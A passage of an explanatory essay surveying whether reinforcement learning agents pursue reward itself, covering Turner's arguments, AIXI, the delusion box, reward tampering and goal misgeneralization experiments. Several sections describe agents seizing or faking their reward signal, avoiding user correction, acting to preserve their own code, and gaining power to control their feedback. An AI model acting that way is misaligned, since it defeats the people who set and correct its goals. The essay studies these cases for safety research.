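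Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, and on three of them the rater is mistaken and approves only a wrong answer. An agent that aims at the truth gets 97 rewards, while one that aims at reward can get all 100, so training will tend to move the policy away from truth. But an agent that aims at the rater's approval, or at saying whatever the rater already believes, also gets 100, without needing to care about the number that the approval produces. Christiano and Finnveden are therefore right that selection can favour something closer to reward than the intended task. But it favours aiming at the reward signal over aiming at approval only if training includes cases where the two differ, such as a chance to alter the recorded score.

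Factors other than score also influence which policy emerges. Steve Byrnes, who develops theories of how the brain learns, argues in the same discussion that after a few early rewards an agent might come to like the task, the reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which. He adds that other parts of training, such as *regularization*, which penalises some kinds of complexity in the network, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

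Those features might also favour reward seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage, because training reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in more situations. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets could use one thought, "do what scores well here", for both. Turner had also written in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward in many of them, while reinforcing each task's own routines only in that task. But he pointed out that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and reward is only one of the motives that could lead them to do so. Neither he nor Redwood Research has shown how large the advantage would be.

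### Do convergence theorems settle it?

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find a policy that gets the highest possible return. One is *value iteration*, which keeps a table with a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for the states that can follow it. A large reward raises the values of the states that lead to it, then of the states that lead to those, and so on. If the learner can get either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1,000 fifty steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the later reward worth about 5 now, so the learner will pass up the smaller reward to get it.

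Turner gives the example of cocaine on the other side of the world. If the drug produced an enormous reward and people learned by value iteration, its value would eventually spread back to wherever they were, and they would set off to get it. Not everyone does this. The theorems assume that the learner tries everything or already knows what everything leads to, but a person who tried every possible action would soon be dead. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to intelligent agents in the real world, "even in spirit".

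He is right that nobody can infer from such a theorem that a real agent will discover how to seize its own reward. In the lever program, for example, if the policy never presses a lever, no reward from that lever can enter an update. But there are other reasons to expect agents to find unusual sources of reward. Oliver Sourbut observes that much of designing these algorithms is getting them to explore *enough*, and that a simulated agent can die and start again. A neural network also generalises, so an update for one action may make similar untried actions more likely.

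Christiano questions whether the argument needs exploration. If the intended task and the reward already differ in ordinary training data, as with the mistaken rater, the agent will encounter the difference without trying anything unusual. Incomplete exploration would then protect only against rarer kinds of reward seeking, such as tampering with the machine that records the score.

Even if its assumptions held, a convergence theorem would guarantee only that the policy gets the reward. A policy made of many narrow habits could do that as well as one that thought about reward, so the theorem wouldn't reveal the agent's motives. On Turner's definition, an optimal policy would count as a reward optimizer wherever tampering yielded the most reward, but to apply the reward theories of desire or the action theory, we would still need to know how it came to make those choices.

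### Would an agent protect the goals it already has?

Turner's third argument applies to agents that understand their own training. Suppose the robot already wants rubbish in the bin, and foresees that pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that wants to press buttons. It would then put away less rubbish, so by its present standards it has a reason not to press the button. The same reasoning works for most other goals, and Turner thinks it is why people who love their dogs don't take a drug that would make them stop caring about dogs.

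He also applies the idea to an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each of which brought a reward of 1, and now finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it gets the blueberry, training will redirect it towards blueberries and it will collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent clever enough to predict the update would also predict the larger reward and go for the blueberry. This assumes that the agent judges its plans by reward, which is the point in dispute. If it judges them by raspberries, predicting a reward of 100 gives it no reason to enter the maze.

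Even so, the argument works only if the agent has a fairly definite goal before it understands the training process and can control what it tries. Policies like the lever program choose partly at random. One that pressed the button with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would still press it about ten times in 10,000 opportunities, and each rewarded press would make the next more likely. Daniel Filan raised a related doubt about an agent that learns to be honest, realises that tricking people would bring more reward, and avoids trying it for fear of changing. He argued that training in a complicated environment should reinforce a tendency to try new things in case they are good, which would push the agent towards tricking people. Turner replied that experience would refine this tendency into trying new things *unless* they threaten one's values. He considered this plausible for people but was less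 sure about AI.

By the same argument, a robot that already cared only about reward would have just as much reason to avoid training that might make it care about rubbish for its own sake. Whether goal protection prevents reward seeking or entrenches it therefore depends on which goals an agent acquires early.

### Language models already know about reward

In 2022 Turner assumed that a network would form a concept of reward late in training, after it had already developed other goals. A sceptic asked why an untrained robot wouldn't start out thinking "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, then do it". Turner asked in return why a robot in a room with blue walls wouldn't start out thinking "if putting rubbish away makes the wall blue, then do it", since a randomly initialised network has no concept of either reward or blue walls.

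A language model begins reinforcement learning differently, because its developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes discussions of reward, reinforcement learning and machines that cheat to get a higher score. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. In 2025 he admitted that he hadn't understood what pretraining would allow, and withdrew the argument that early agents can't think about reward. If thoughts about reward are present from the start and help to produce rewarded answers, an update can strengthen them, as it did for the person thinking about how rewarding her pizza would be.

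He gave further reasons why he had come to think reward optimizers were more likely. A model may have learned from its training data that clever AIs always try to get reward, and then behave as it predicts a clever AI would. He also thinks someone could easily produce a reward optimizer deliberately, perhaps just by telling a model to be one.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He says that to prove him wrong, a trained model would have to choose more reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, when the choice between them is clear. It would have to do this without having been instructed to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns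 the reward. His 2022 definition didn't include this last requirement, so a model that reliably chose reward over the task but never interfered with the scoring would meet that definition without refuting his current prediction. Much of what people call reward hacking in language models could meet only the 2022 definition, or neither, depending on what the models are trying to do when they cheat.

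## When does a learning system treat reward itself as a goal?

Turner's argument is mainly about policies like the lever program, which are trained with reward but don't use it to make choices. Other designs estimate reward and act on their estimates, and a few choose whatever they predict will bring the most reward. Whether a design could pursue reward itself depends on what it compares when it chooses.

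### Scores and value estimates

A policy network trained by REINFORCE computes a score for each action in a given situation and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a softmax. With a softmax, adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score can't be an estimate of how much reward the action will bring.

A value-based learner does estimate this. In Q-learning, the best-known example, the learner keeps an estimate Q for each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After acting, it makes this update:

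Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in next state) − Q(state, action)]

The part in square brackets is a reward prediction error, calculated as if the learner will take the best action next.

Suppose a Q-learner has learned that the left lever pays 1 and the right pays 0, and the experimenter then swaps them. If learning has stopped, it keeps pressing left, just as the lever program would. If learning continues with α = 0.5, its estimate for left halves with each press, to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, but never reaches 0. A learner that always chose the higher estimate would therefore press left forever, so designers usually add some random presses. If the learner randomly presses right after two unrewarded left presses, its estimate for right rises to 0.5, which is higher than the 0.25 for left, so it switches.

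This learner chooses by predicted reward, but the prediction is only a stored number. The learner has no model of where its reward comes from, so it can't infer that tampering with the source would increase its reward. Its estimate for tampering could rise only through experience of tampering, or of something similar.

### Planners

A planner can assess actions it has never tried. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, explore a tree of possible continuations before each move. At each step of this search, the program follows the move with the highest total of

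Q(position, move) + u(position, move)

Here Q is the average value of the positions AlphaGo has explored beyond that move, and u is a bonus for moves it has explored little. A neural network estimates the value of positions where a line of search stops, and AlphaGo also plays quick simulated games from those positions to see who wins. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it explored most.

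Suppose the network rates the position after a capture at 0.6 and the position after a quiet move at 0.5. The search then finds a strong reply to the capture, and the positions after that reply average only 0.2, so the program plays the quiet move.

AlphaZero compares predicted results of the game. If its search reaches the end of a game, it applies the rules to the simulated board and counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1. It represents only boards, not the computer that records the result, so it can't consider a plan to alter the record. If it wants anything, the natural candidate is winning, which is the reward object.

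In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes several answers, a second network called a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If the reward model overrates long answers, the system will tend to return long ones, even if the language model has no preference for length.

### Are policies without planning the special case?

Gwern objects that Turner treats planners such as AlphaZero as awkward exceptions. He argues that we should expect any very capable agent to plan, which would make policies that merely react the special case. He adds that researchers in the early 1990s already had planners in mind when they talked about reinforcement learning.

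Turner answered that reward isn't the optimization target in AlphaZero either. The search relies on the network's value estimates, which might reflect something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if AlphaZero's performance came mostly from searching directly over the reward signal.

Gwern replied that the network is just a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves search time. A long enough search would follow every line of play to its end and replace every estimate with the true result. He also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that aimed to capture pieces would do neither.

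The style of play is good evidence that these programs pursue victory rather than captures. In practice no search gets to the end of every line in Go, so errors in the network can still affect the moves, and Turner is right to that extent. But much of the disagreement is about words. Both could accept that AlphaZero plays to win, which Gwern counts as optimizing reward, while Turner lists winning among the things a program might pursue *instead of* the reward signal.

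Gwern's other objection is that a training algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that plans. His example is a network with a memory that receives its past rewards as an input. REINFORCE trains it on two levers whose rewards sometimes swap. If the rewards swap again after training, the network presses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then abruptly switches to the other.

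A learner that weighs the evidence well should switch levers after about five unrewarded presses in a row. Suppose the good lever gives a reward half the time, the other never does, and the odds that the two have just swapped are 1 to 19. Each unrewarded press doubles those odds, because it is certain after a swap and has a probability of one half otherwise. The odds are 16 to 19 after four failures and 32 to 19 after five, at which point the other lever is more likely to give a reward.

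So we can't infer that a policy doesn't plan for reward just because the rule that trained it is simple. Gwern compares this to evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who do. This doesn't settle whether this network *wants* reward. Gwern notes that a rule needing much less computation could replace it: repeat the last choice while recent rewards are high enough, and otherwise switch. That rule uses past reward as a cue but contains nothing that looks like a desire for more.

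### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal reinforcement learner, has no such ambiguity. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of length ℓ starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so one that is 10 bits long counts four times as much as one that is 12 bits long. Using this mixture to predict what will happen, AIXI takes the action with the highest value, where

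value of an action = average over possible observations of (reward now + value of the best next action)

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI more a theory than an algorithm. No computer could run it, because it requires a calculation over all programs. Researchers still use it as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a definition that measures an agent's intelligence by its expected total reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure.

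AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations and predicts it the same way it predicts everything else. Its hypotheses can therefore include the wires that carry the reward and the person who holds the button that gives it. Unlike AlphaZero, AIXI can compare a plan to do the task with a plan to take over the wires, and it will choose whichever it expects to bring more reward.

### The delusion box

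In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent modelled on AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. They split the world into an inner environment, which the agent's ordinary actions affect, and a *delusion box*, which everything the agent observes must pass through. These observations include the agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1. The box initially passes everything on unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run.

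The agent could program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability it gives to there being such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau argue as follows:

1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect more than P × 1, even if trying brings almost nothing when there is no box.
2. If it doesn't try, it can expect less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. This generously allows it full reward in any world without a box.
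3. The first amount exceeds the second once P > 1 / (2 − r̄), so by then the agent will use the box.

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The arguments also depend on the agent having explored enough for P to reach the required threshold. An agent that found no evidence of a box would never reach it.

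Ring and Orseau considered three other agents, none of which receives a reward signal. The first tries to reach a goal, which its program recognises from its observations, so it would use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. The second tries to predict its inputs, so it would use the box to feed itself a stream that is easy to predict. The third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It wouldn't use the box all the time, because the box's output would teach it nothing about the world outside.

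The goal-seeking agent has the same problem because only the appearance of success matters to it. It wants to see tea in the cupboard, so a convincing picture of tea would satisfy it.

In a further version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau analyse a simple case in which the code is either the original or that of a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0. While the original code is running, the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step. Only losing that code could lower the reward, so the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

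*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes one designed to illustrate seizing the reward signal. It describes this as rational "almost by definition" for anything that wants to maximize reward. That may be true, but Turner claims that trained policies usually don't want to maximize reward.

### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau gave their agent a ready-made way to alter its inputs. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out for itself that controlling its inputs pays. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera shows the number to the agent, and the number the agent sees is its reward. Informally, the premises are:

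- The agent plans its actions to get as much reward as possible over the long term.
- It notices that its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number its camera saw.
- It has no strong innate conviction that the box is what matters.
- It is rational enough to test both possibilities if it can do so without risking much reward.
- It can intervene in its own feedback, for instance by putting something in front of the camera.

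Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent writes 1 on a piece of paper and holds it between the box and the camera. The agent should get a reward of 0.6 if reward depends on the number on the box, or 1 if it depends on what the camera sees. It gets 1, so the number on the box no longer explains all its past rewards, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and gives the hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, the test could earn the agent an extra 0.4 on each remaining step, so the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4. Even if the agent gave up a whole step's reward to run the test, it would lose only 0.6.

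Cohen and Hutter then argue that such an agent would be dangerous. It could always use more energy to slightly reduce the chance that an asteroid or a person would damage the camera, so it would compete with us for all available energy. This step also assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, people would have no energy left to grow food.

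The premise about innate convictions is open to doubt, because a designer might be able to build in a strong bias towards the box. But the conclusion depends mostly on the premise that the agent plans to maximize reward. If it does, it is hard to see why it would respect the difference between the box and the paper. The argument doesn't show that training produces such agents.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) similarly write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. But Turner's raspberry seeker doesn't judge its plans by reward, so it has no reason to act on that incentive.

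### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent that plans for high reward may still gain nothing by tampering with its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study a design in which the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. They trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

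A standard agent adds up the reward it will actually receive at each future time t, using whatever reward function is in place then. If θₜ stands for the function's settings at time t, its total is

R(state₁; θ₁) + R(state₂; θ₂) + R(state₃; θ₃) + …

It can raise this total by improving the states or by changing the settings. An agent of Schmidhuber's kind, choosing at time 1, uses θ₁ throughout:

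R(state₁; θ₁) + R(state₂; θ₁) + R(state₃; θ₁) + …

Changing the later settings no longer raises the total directly, but it could still affect it indirectly, because those settings will guide the agent's later choices.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a diamond and two rocks. The designer wants only the diamond in the goal area, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for the diamond. If the agent passes a square that represents the user, the function changes to the intended one. The agent can also flip the reward settings itself by stepping on two other squares.

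| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Counts the reward it will actually receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1, then collects everything |
| Current function, foresees change | Uses today's function, and expects later functions to guide its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores change | Uses today's function, and plans as if it will always be in charge | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects the diamond |
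| Direct learner | Tries to find out which function the user intends | Visits the user first if it trusts the correction, then collects the diamond |

The standard agent can get a reward of 3 at each step by changing the settings, but only 2 by collecting rocks under the original settings. The agent that foresees change doesn't want the extra reward, but it has a reason to keep the user from correcting it, since a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. Turner makes this point about agents that protect their goals. The agent that ignores change has no such reason, so it lets the user turn it into a diamond collector.

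Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. This definition doesn't require the agent to realise that the event would help. The results therefore show which actions would increase the observed reward under each design, but they aren't enough to establish what an agent wants.

They also depend on assumptions that could fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might change it to appear cooperative. For the agent that foresees change, the reward function's settings must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to see how the user reacts.

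Using today's function doesn't stop the agent from feeding it misleading input. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, is to apply the function to what the agent *believes* about the world. An agent that has just taped up a picture knows it isn't a diamond, so it gets no reward for seeing it. This works only if the function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to change how it forms them. The designer still has to choose a good reward function.

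A planner can therefore use a reward function at every step without pursuing the reward signal. If it wants anything, it wants the outcomes that the function favours. AlphaZero comes close to this when it applies the rules of Go to an imagined board. But Everitt and colleagues analyse agents with a given objective, and leave open what a network would come to pursue after training.

### Desires that reward writes

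Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learner that can't look up its reward function. Its planner has to learn what to pursue from experience, which means learning both how the world works and which parts of it bring reward. Byrnes thinks human brains work roughly like this.

He pictures the learner as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The agent, which he names DEDRA, starts with no desires. It builds a model of the world, assigns desirability to the things in the model, and carries out the plans that look most desirable. The demon stands for the learning rule. It sees the reward signal and how strongly DEDRA desired what just happened, but understands nothing about the world. If DEDRA gave something 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever DEDRA was thinking about.

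The system as a whole maximizes reward in the sense that it keeps editing the desires to fit the reward signal. But DEDRA chooses according to its desires, which are about things in its model of the world, such as sweets or friends. The reward signal is just one more thing it might come to desire. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* drive for reward, which means wanting more of it other things being equal, from a *strong* one, which means caring about nothing else. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, because many other things will also have received credit for reward.

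He gives three reasons why even a weak drive might not develop. First, learning may mainly credit what comes just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal comes too late to get that credit. Second, the learning rule may favour simple sensory features over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal". The third reason, which he calls "Finders Keepers", follows from the prediction-error equation. A child learns to expect a reward of 1 from sweets, at which point the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0. Years later she learns that a certain signal in her brain accompanies every sweet. The error is still 0, so she does not learn to desire the signal.

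Finders Keepers protects the planner only while its predictions are accurate. If DEDRA stumbled on a way to trigger the signal without sweets, the reward would be unexpected, and the demon would make whatever led to it more desirable. A planner that foresaw this might avoid the trigger, as Turner's robot avoids its button, or try to disable the demon. Byrnes expects the planner to try to disable the demon by default but doesn't think it has to. People who prefer chocolate ice cream, for example, don't usually mind if they come to prefer strawberry.

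DEDRA and AIXI differ mainly in where reward enters their calculations. AIXI predicts its future reward as an event in the world and picks the plan that it expects to yield the most. DEDRA's desirability scores come from past reward but are assigned to other things, such as sweets. If each learned that someone had cut the reward wire, AIXI would no longer have a reason to seek the sweets, but DEDRA would keep wanting them until the demon saw that no reward was arriving and removed the desire.

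This model also helps distinguish the two reward theories of desire. DEDRA's desires are learned and come before the reward arrives, as in Pober's theory. Schroeder would look instead at what the demon treats as a reward, which might include things that DEDRA has never tried and doesn't yet want.

### Is reward a measure of success?

*Two notions of a goal* agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but denies that reward merely shapes them from outside. For an animal, eating an ice cream might be a target state, and the success metric is the value its reward signal conveys when it eats one. The essay holds that an agent acquires target states by optimizing for the success metric, so reward is an optimization target as the success metric but typically not as a target state.

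The essay's main argument concerns agents that never stop learning. Such an agent must sometimes choose between pursuing the best thing it knows and trying something that might turn out better. The essay argues that the agent needs a common measure to make these choices, and that reward provides one. It adds that many neuroscientists think animals compare very different options on a single scale of value.

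The Conversation's example of choosing between medical treatments can show what the argument requires. Suppose a doctor has a treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients, and a new one that is equally likely to cure 90 per cent or 10 per cent. For her last patient she should use the old treatment, because the new one has, on average, only a 50 per cent chance of working. With 100 patients left to treat, she should probably try the new one on a few, because it might prove better and let her cure 30 more in every hundred. To compare these options, she has to count present and future cures on the same scale.

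But the doctor's scale is cures, which are what she wants. She needn't also care about a signal in her brain that rises with each cure. By this argument, an agent that explores *well* needs a common measure, but that measure could be either the reward signal or the thing that reward tracks. An agent that explores badly may not need one. The Q-learner that occasionally presses a random lever doesn't weigh anything when it does so.

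The essay partly accepts this in a footnote, which says that reward signals are better understood as *evidence* of value than as what value consists in. The signal would then be somewhat like depth perception, which tells us how far away things are but isn't itself the distance. On that view, an agent that seized its reward signal would be falsifying its evidence, which would be a mistake by its own standard.

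Once training ends, most artificial agents act only on the goals they already have. The success metric shaped those goals during training, but it no longer corrects them when the world changes.

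## What do game-playing agents pursue when reward and its usual signs come apart?

Mikulik's mazes with red exit doors were a thought experiment about training that can't separate the reward object from its correlates. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on the same problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks on simple video games, then changed the levels so that the reward object no longer appeared where it always had.

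### The coin moves

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the game. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. It trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising routes.

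The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place. Running into the first enemy would have been a failure of capability instead.

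It is hard to say how often the agent ignores the coin, because the coin is often in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

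Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, and an agent they retrained with it got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. So even an agent that goes for the coin misses it fairly often, and the standard agent scored much closer to the crude program than to the retrained agent. Langosco and colleagues instead used a baseline that estimates how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

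*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but doesn't specify what counts as low. This matters in CoinRun, where a score of 59 per cent is low for an agent trying to get coins but normal for one that isn't.

### How much variety prevents it?

The effect is easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more randomness helped further. Going by Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in roughly 45 per cent of those levels. It would lose only about 1 per cent of the available reward overall, but that was apparently enough to change what training produced.

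Rohin Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins wherever they were placed. CoinRun therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce agents that pursue reward correlates when training gives them no reason to do otherwise, not that it generally does.

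In a second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within progressively larger regions around the corner. These agents found the cheese more often but still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

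A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), explains mathematically why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1 of every 10,000 training levels, and an agent that always goes right gets no reward in those levels. It still earns 99.99 per cent of the possible reward, so training that gets close to the highest average reward could easily produce such an agent.

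The paper proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected *regret*, where regret is the gap between what a policy earns in a situation and what the best policy would earn there. In the unusual level, the agent that goes right has the maximum possible regret, which now counts in full even though the level is rare. The paper proves that policies that come close to this objective are robust to goal misgeneralization. But the method can only help with differences between reward and its usual signs that appear somewhere in the training levels.

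### Colours and keys

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward fitted "find lines" and "find yellow things" equally well, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which the designer intended.

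In the *keys and chests* game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

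The agent may never have treated keys as a means to reward. If so, it didn't go from wanting them as a means to wanting them for their own sake. Keys come earlier than the reward, and Langosco and colleagues suggest they may have been easier to learn to pursue. An update can make key collecting more likely without the agent representing what keys are for.

### What about the reward signal?

These experiments separate the reward object from its correlates, but they don't test whether an agent wants the reward signal. The signal isn't among the pixels the agent sees. In CoinRun and the cheese maze, it arrives just as the game ends, so the agent never acts after receiving it. The agent also has no button or score to tamper with. An agent that wanted the signal above all, and believed it came from the right-hand end of the level, would also run past the coin.

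That description is unlikely given what we know about the network, which is small and has no memory. The fact that it runs past the coin is not further evidence against the description.

Another experiment comes closer to a test because it compares the policy with its critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave high values to screens near the end of the level, and that a coin on the screen had no discernible effect on them. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had been aiming for the highest predicted reward, the agent should have stopped there or come back. But it went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

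So this policy doesn't pursue what its own critic predicts will be rewarding, even though the policy and critic share most of their network and were trained on the same rewards. The result doesn't rule out that the policy contains some other prediction of reward that nobody has found. But it does mean we can't tell what an agent pursues from its value estimates.

### A goal or a habit?

The permeable wall shows that the agent was going right and not just going to the wall. But the experiment doesn't show whether it *wants* to go right or has a habit of going right, because the agent would pass through the wall in either case.

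Saying that an agent has a goal explains more than saying it has a habit only if it predicts something the habit doesn't. Suppose the only way to the right-hand end of a level began with a long detour to the left. An agent with a habit of pressing right would get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching the right-hand end would go left, if it could work out the route. The CoinRun agent does jump over obstacles, but that could be another habit, triggered by seeing them.

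Turning off the reward might expose a habit in an animal, but it wouldn't help here. Like Gwern's two-option network, the CoinRun network couldn't detect the change once training had stopped, so it would keep moving right whichever description was correct.

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness using an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of a system's path. The system is either an "agent" heading for some goal or a "device" that responds to what it observes according to a fixed table. The better explanation is the one that makes the path more probable. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the probability that the system was an agent was more than 99.9 per cent for a path to the goal's former location, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered until it happened to reach a memorised route.

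The goal explanation is better partly because it is simpler. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, the chance of guessing the right one in advance is about 1 in 400. To get the same 20-move path from a table with an entry for each square, we would have to guess 20 moves correctly. With four possible moves each time, the chance of that is about one in a trillion. The researchers' devices were at an even greater disadvantage, because they could detect only what kind of square was in front of them.

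But this method doesn't help much with CoinRun, because "always press right" is about as simple as "get as far right as possible". Langosco and colleagues tried it only on paths they constructed for the purpose, and they say the calculation soon becomes impractical in more complex environments.

The maze agents give better evidence of a goal. Their mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and the route to the top right corner may begin by going down or left. An agent that reaches that corner in mazes it has never seen isn't just pressing up and right.

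*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for examining an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In its behavioural tests, a language model agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, as one would expect if it had a goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it. Researchers had already looked for internal evidence of goals in game-playing networks.

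### Editing the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The team tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere and the route to it branched off from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent.

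Mini and colleagues could predict whether the agent would go to the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the branching point. At the same walking distance, cheese attracted the agent more when it was closer in a straight line. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Someone could instead describe the behaviour as a habit triggered by the sight of nearby cheese.

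The team found 11 channels, out of 128 halfway through the network, whose activity marked where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the branching point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in that maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

They also set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went towards the spot corresponding to that activation. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

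Mini and colleagues describe this as changing the network's goal. But the edited network behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else, which sounds more like giving it a false belief. If someone persuades a man that his keys are in the garden, he will look there, but what he wants hasn't changed. Changing what the network wanted would require leaving its information about the cheese alone and altering how strongly that information draws it toward the cheese.

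The team came closest to this with what they call a cheese vector, the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, though the effect was often what one would expect if the network no longer saw any. Adding it didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. So the edits show that the network uses the cheese's location to choose its route, which a fixed habit of heading for the corner wouldn't require, but they don't isolate anything like a desire for cheese.

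### Planning in Sokoban

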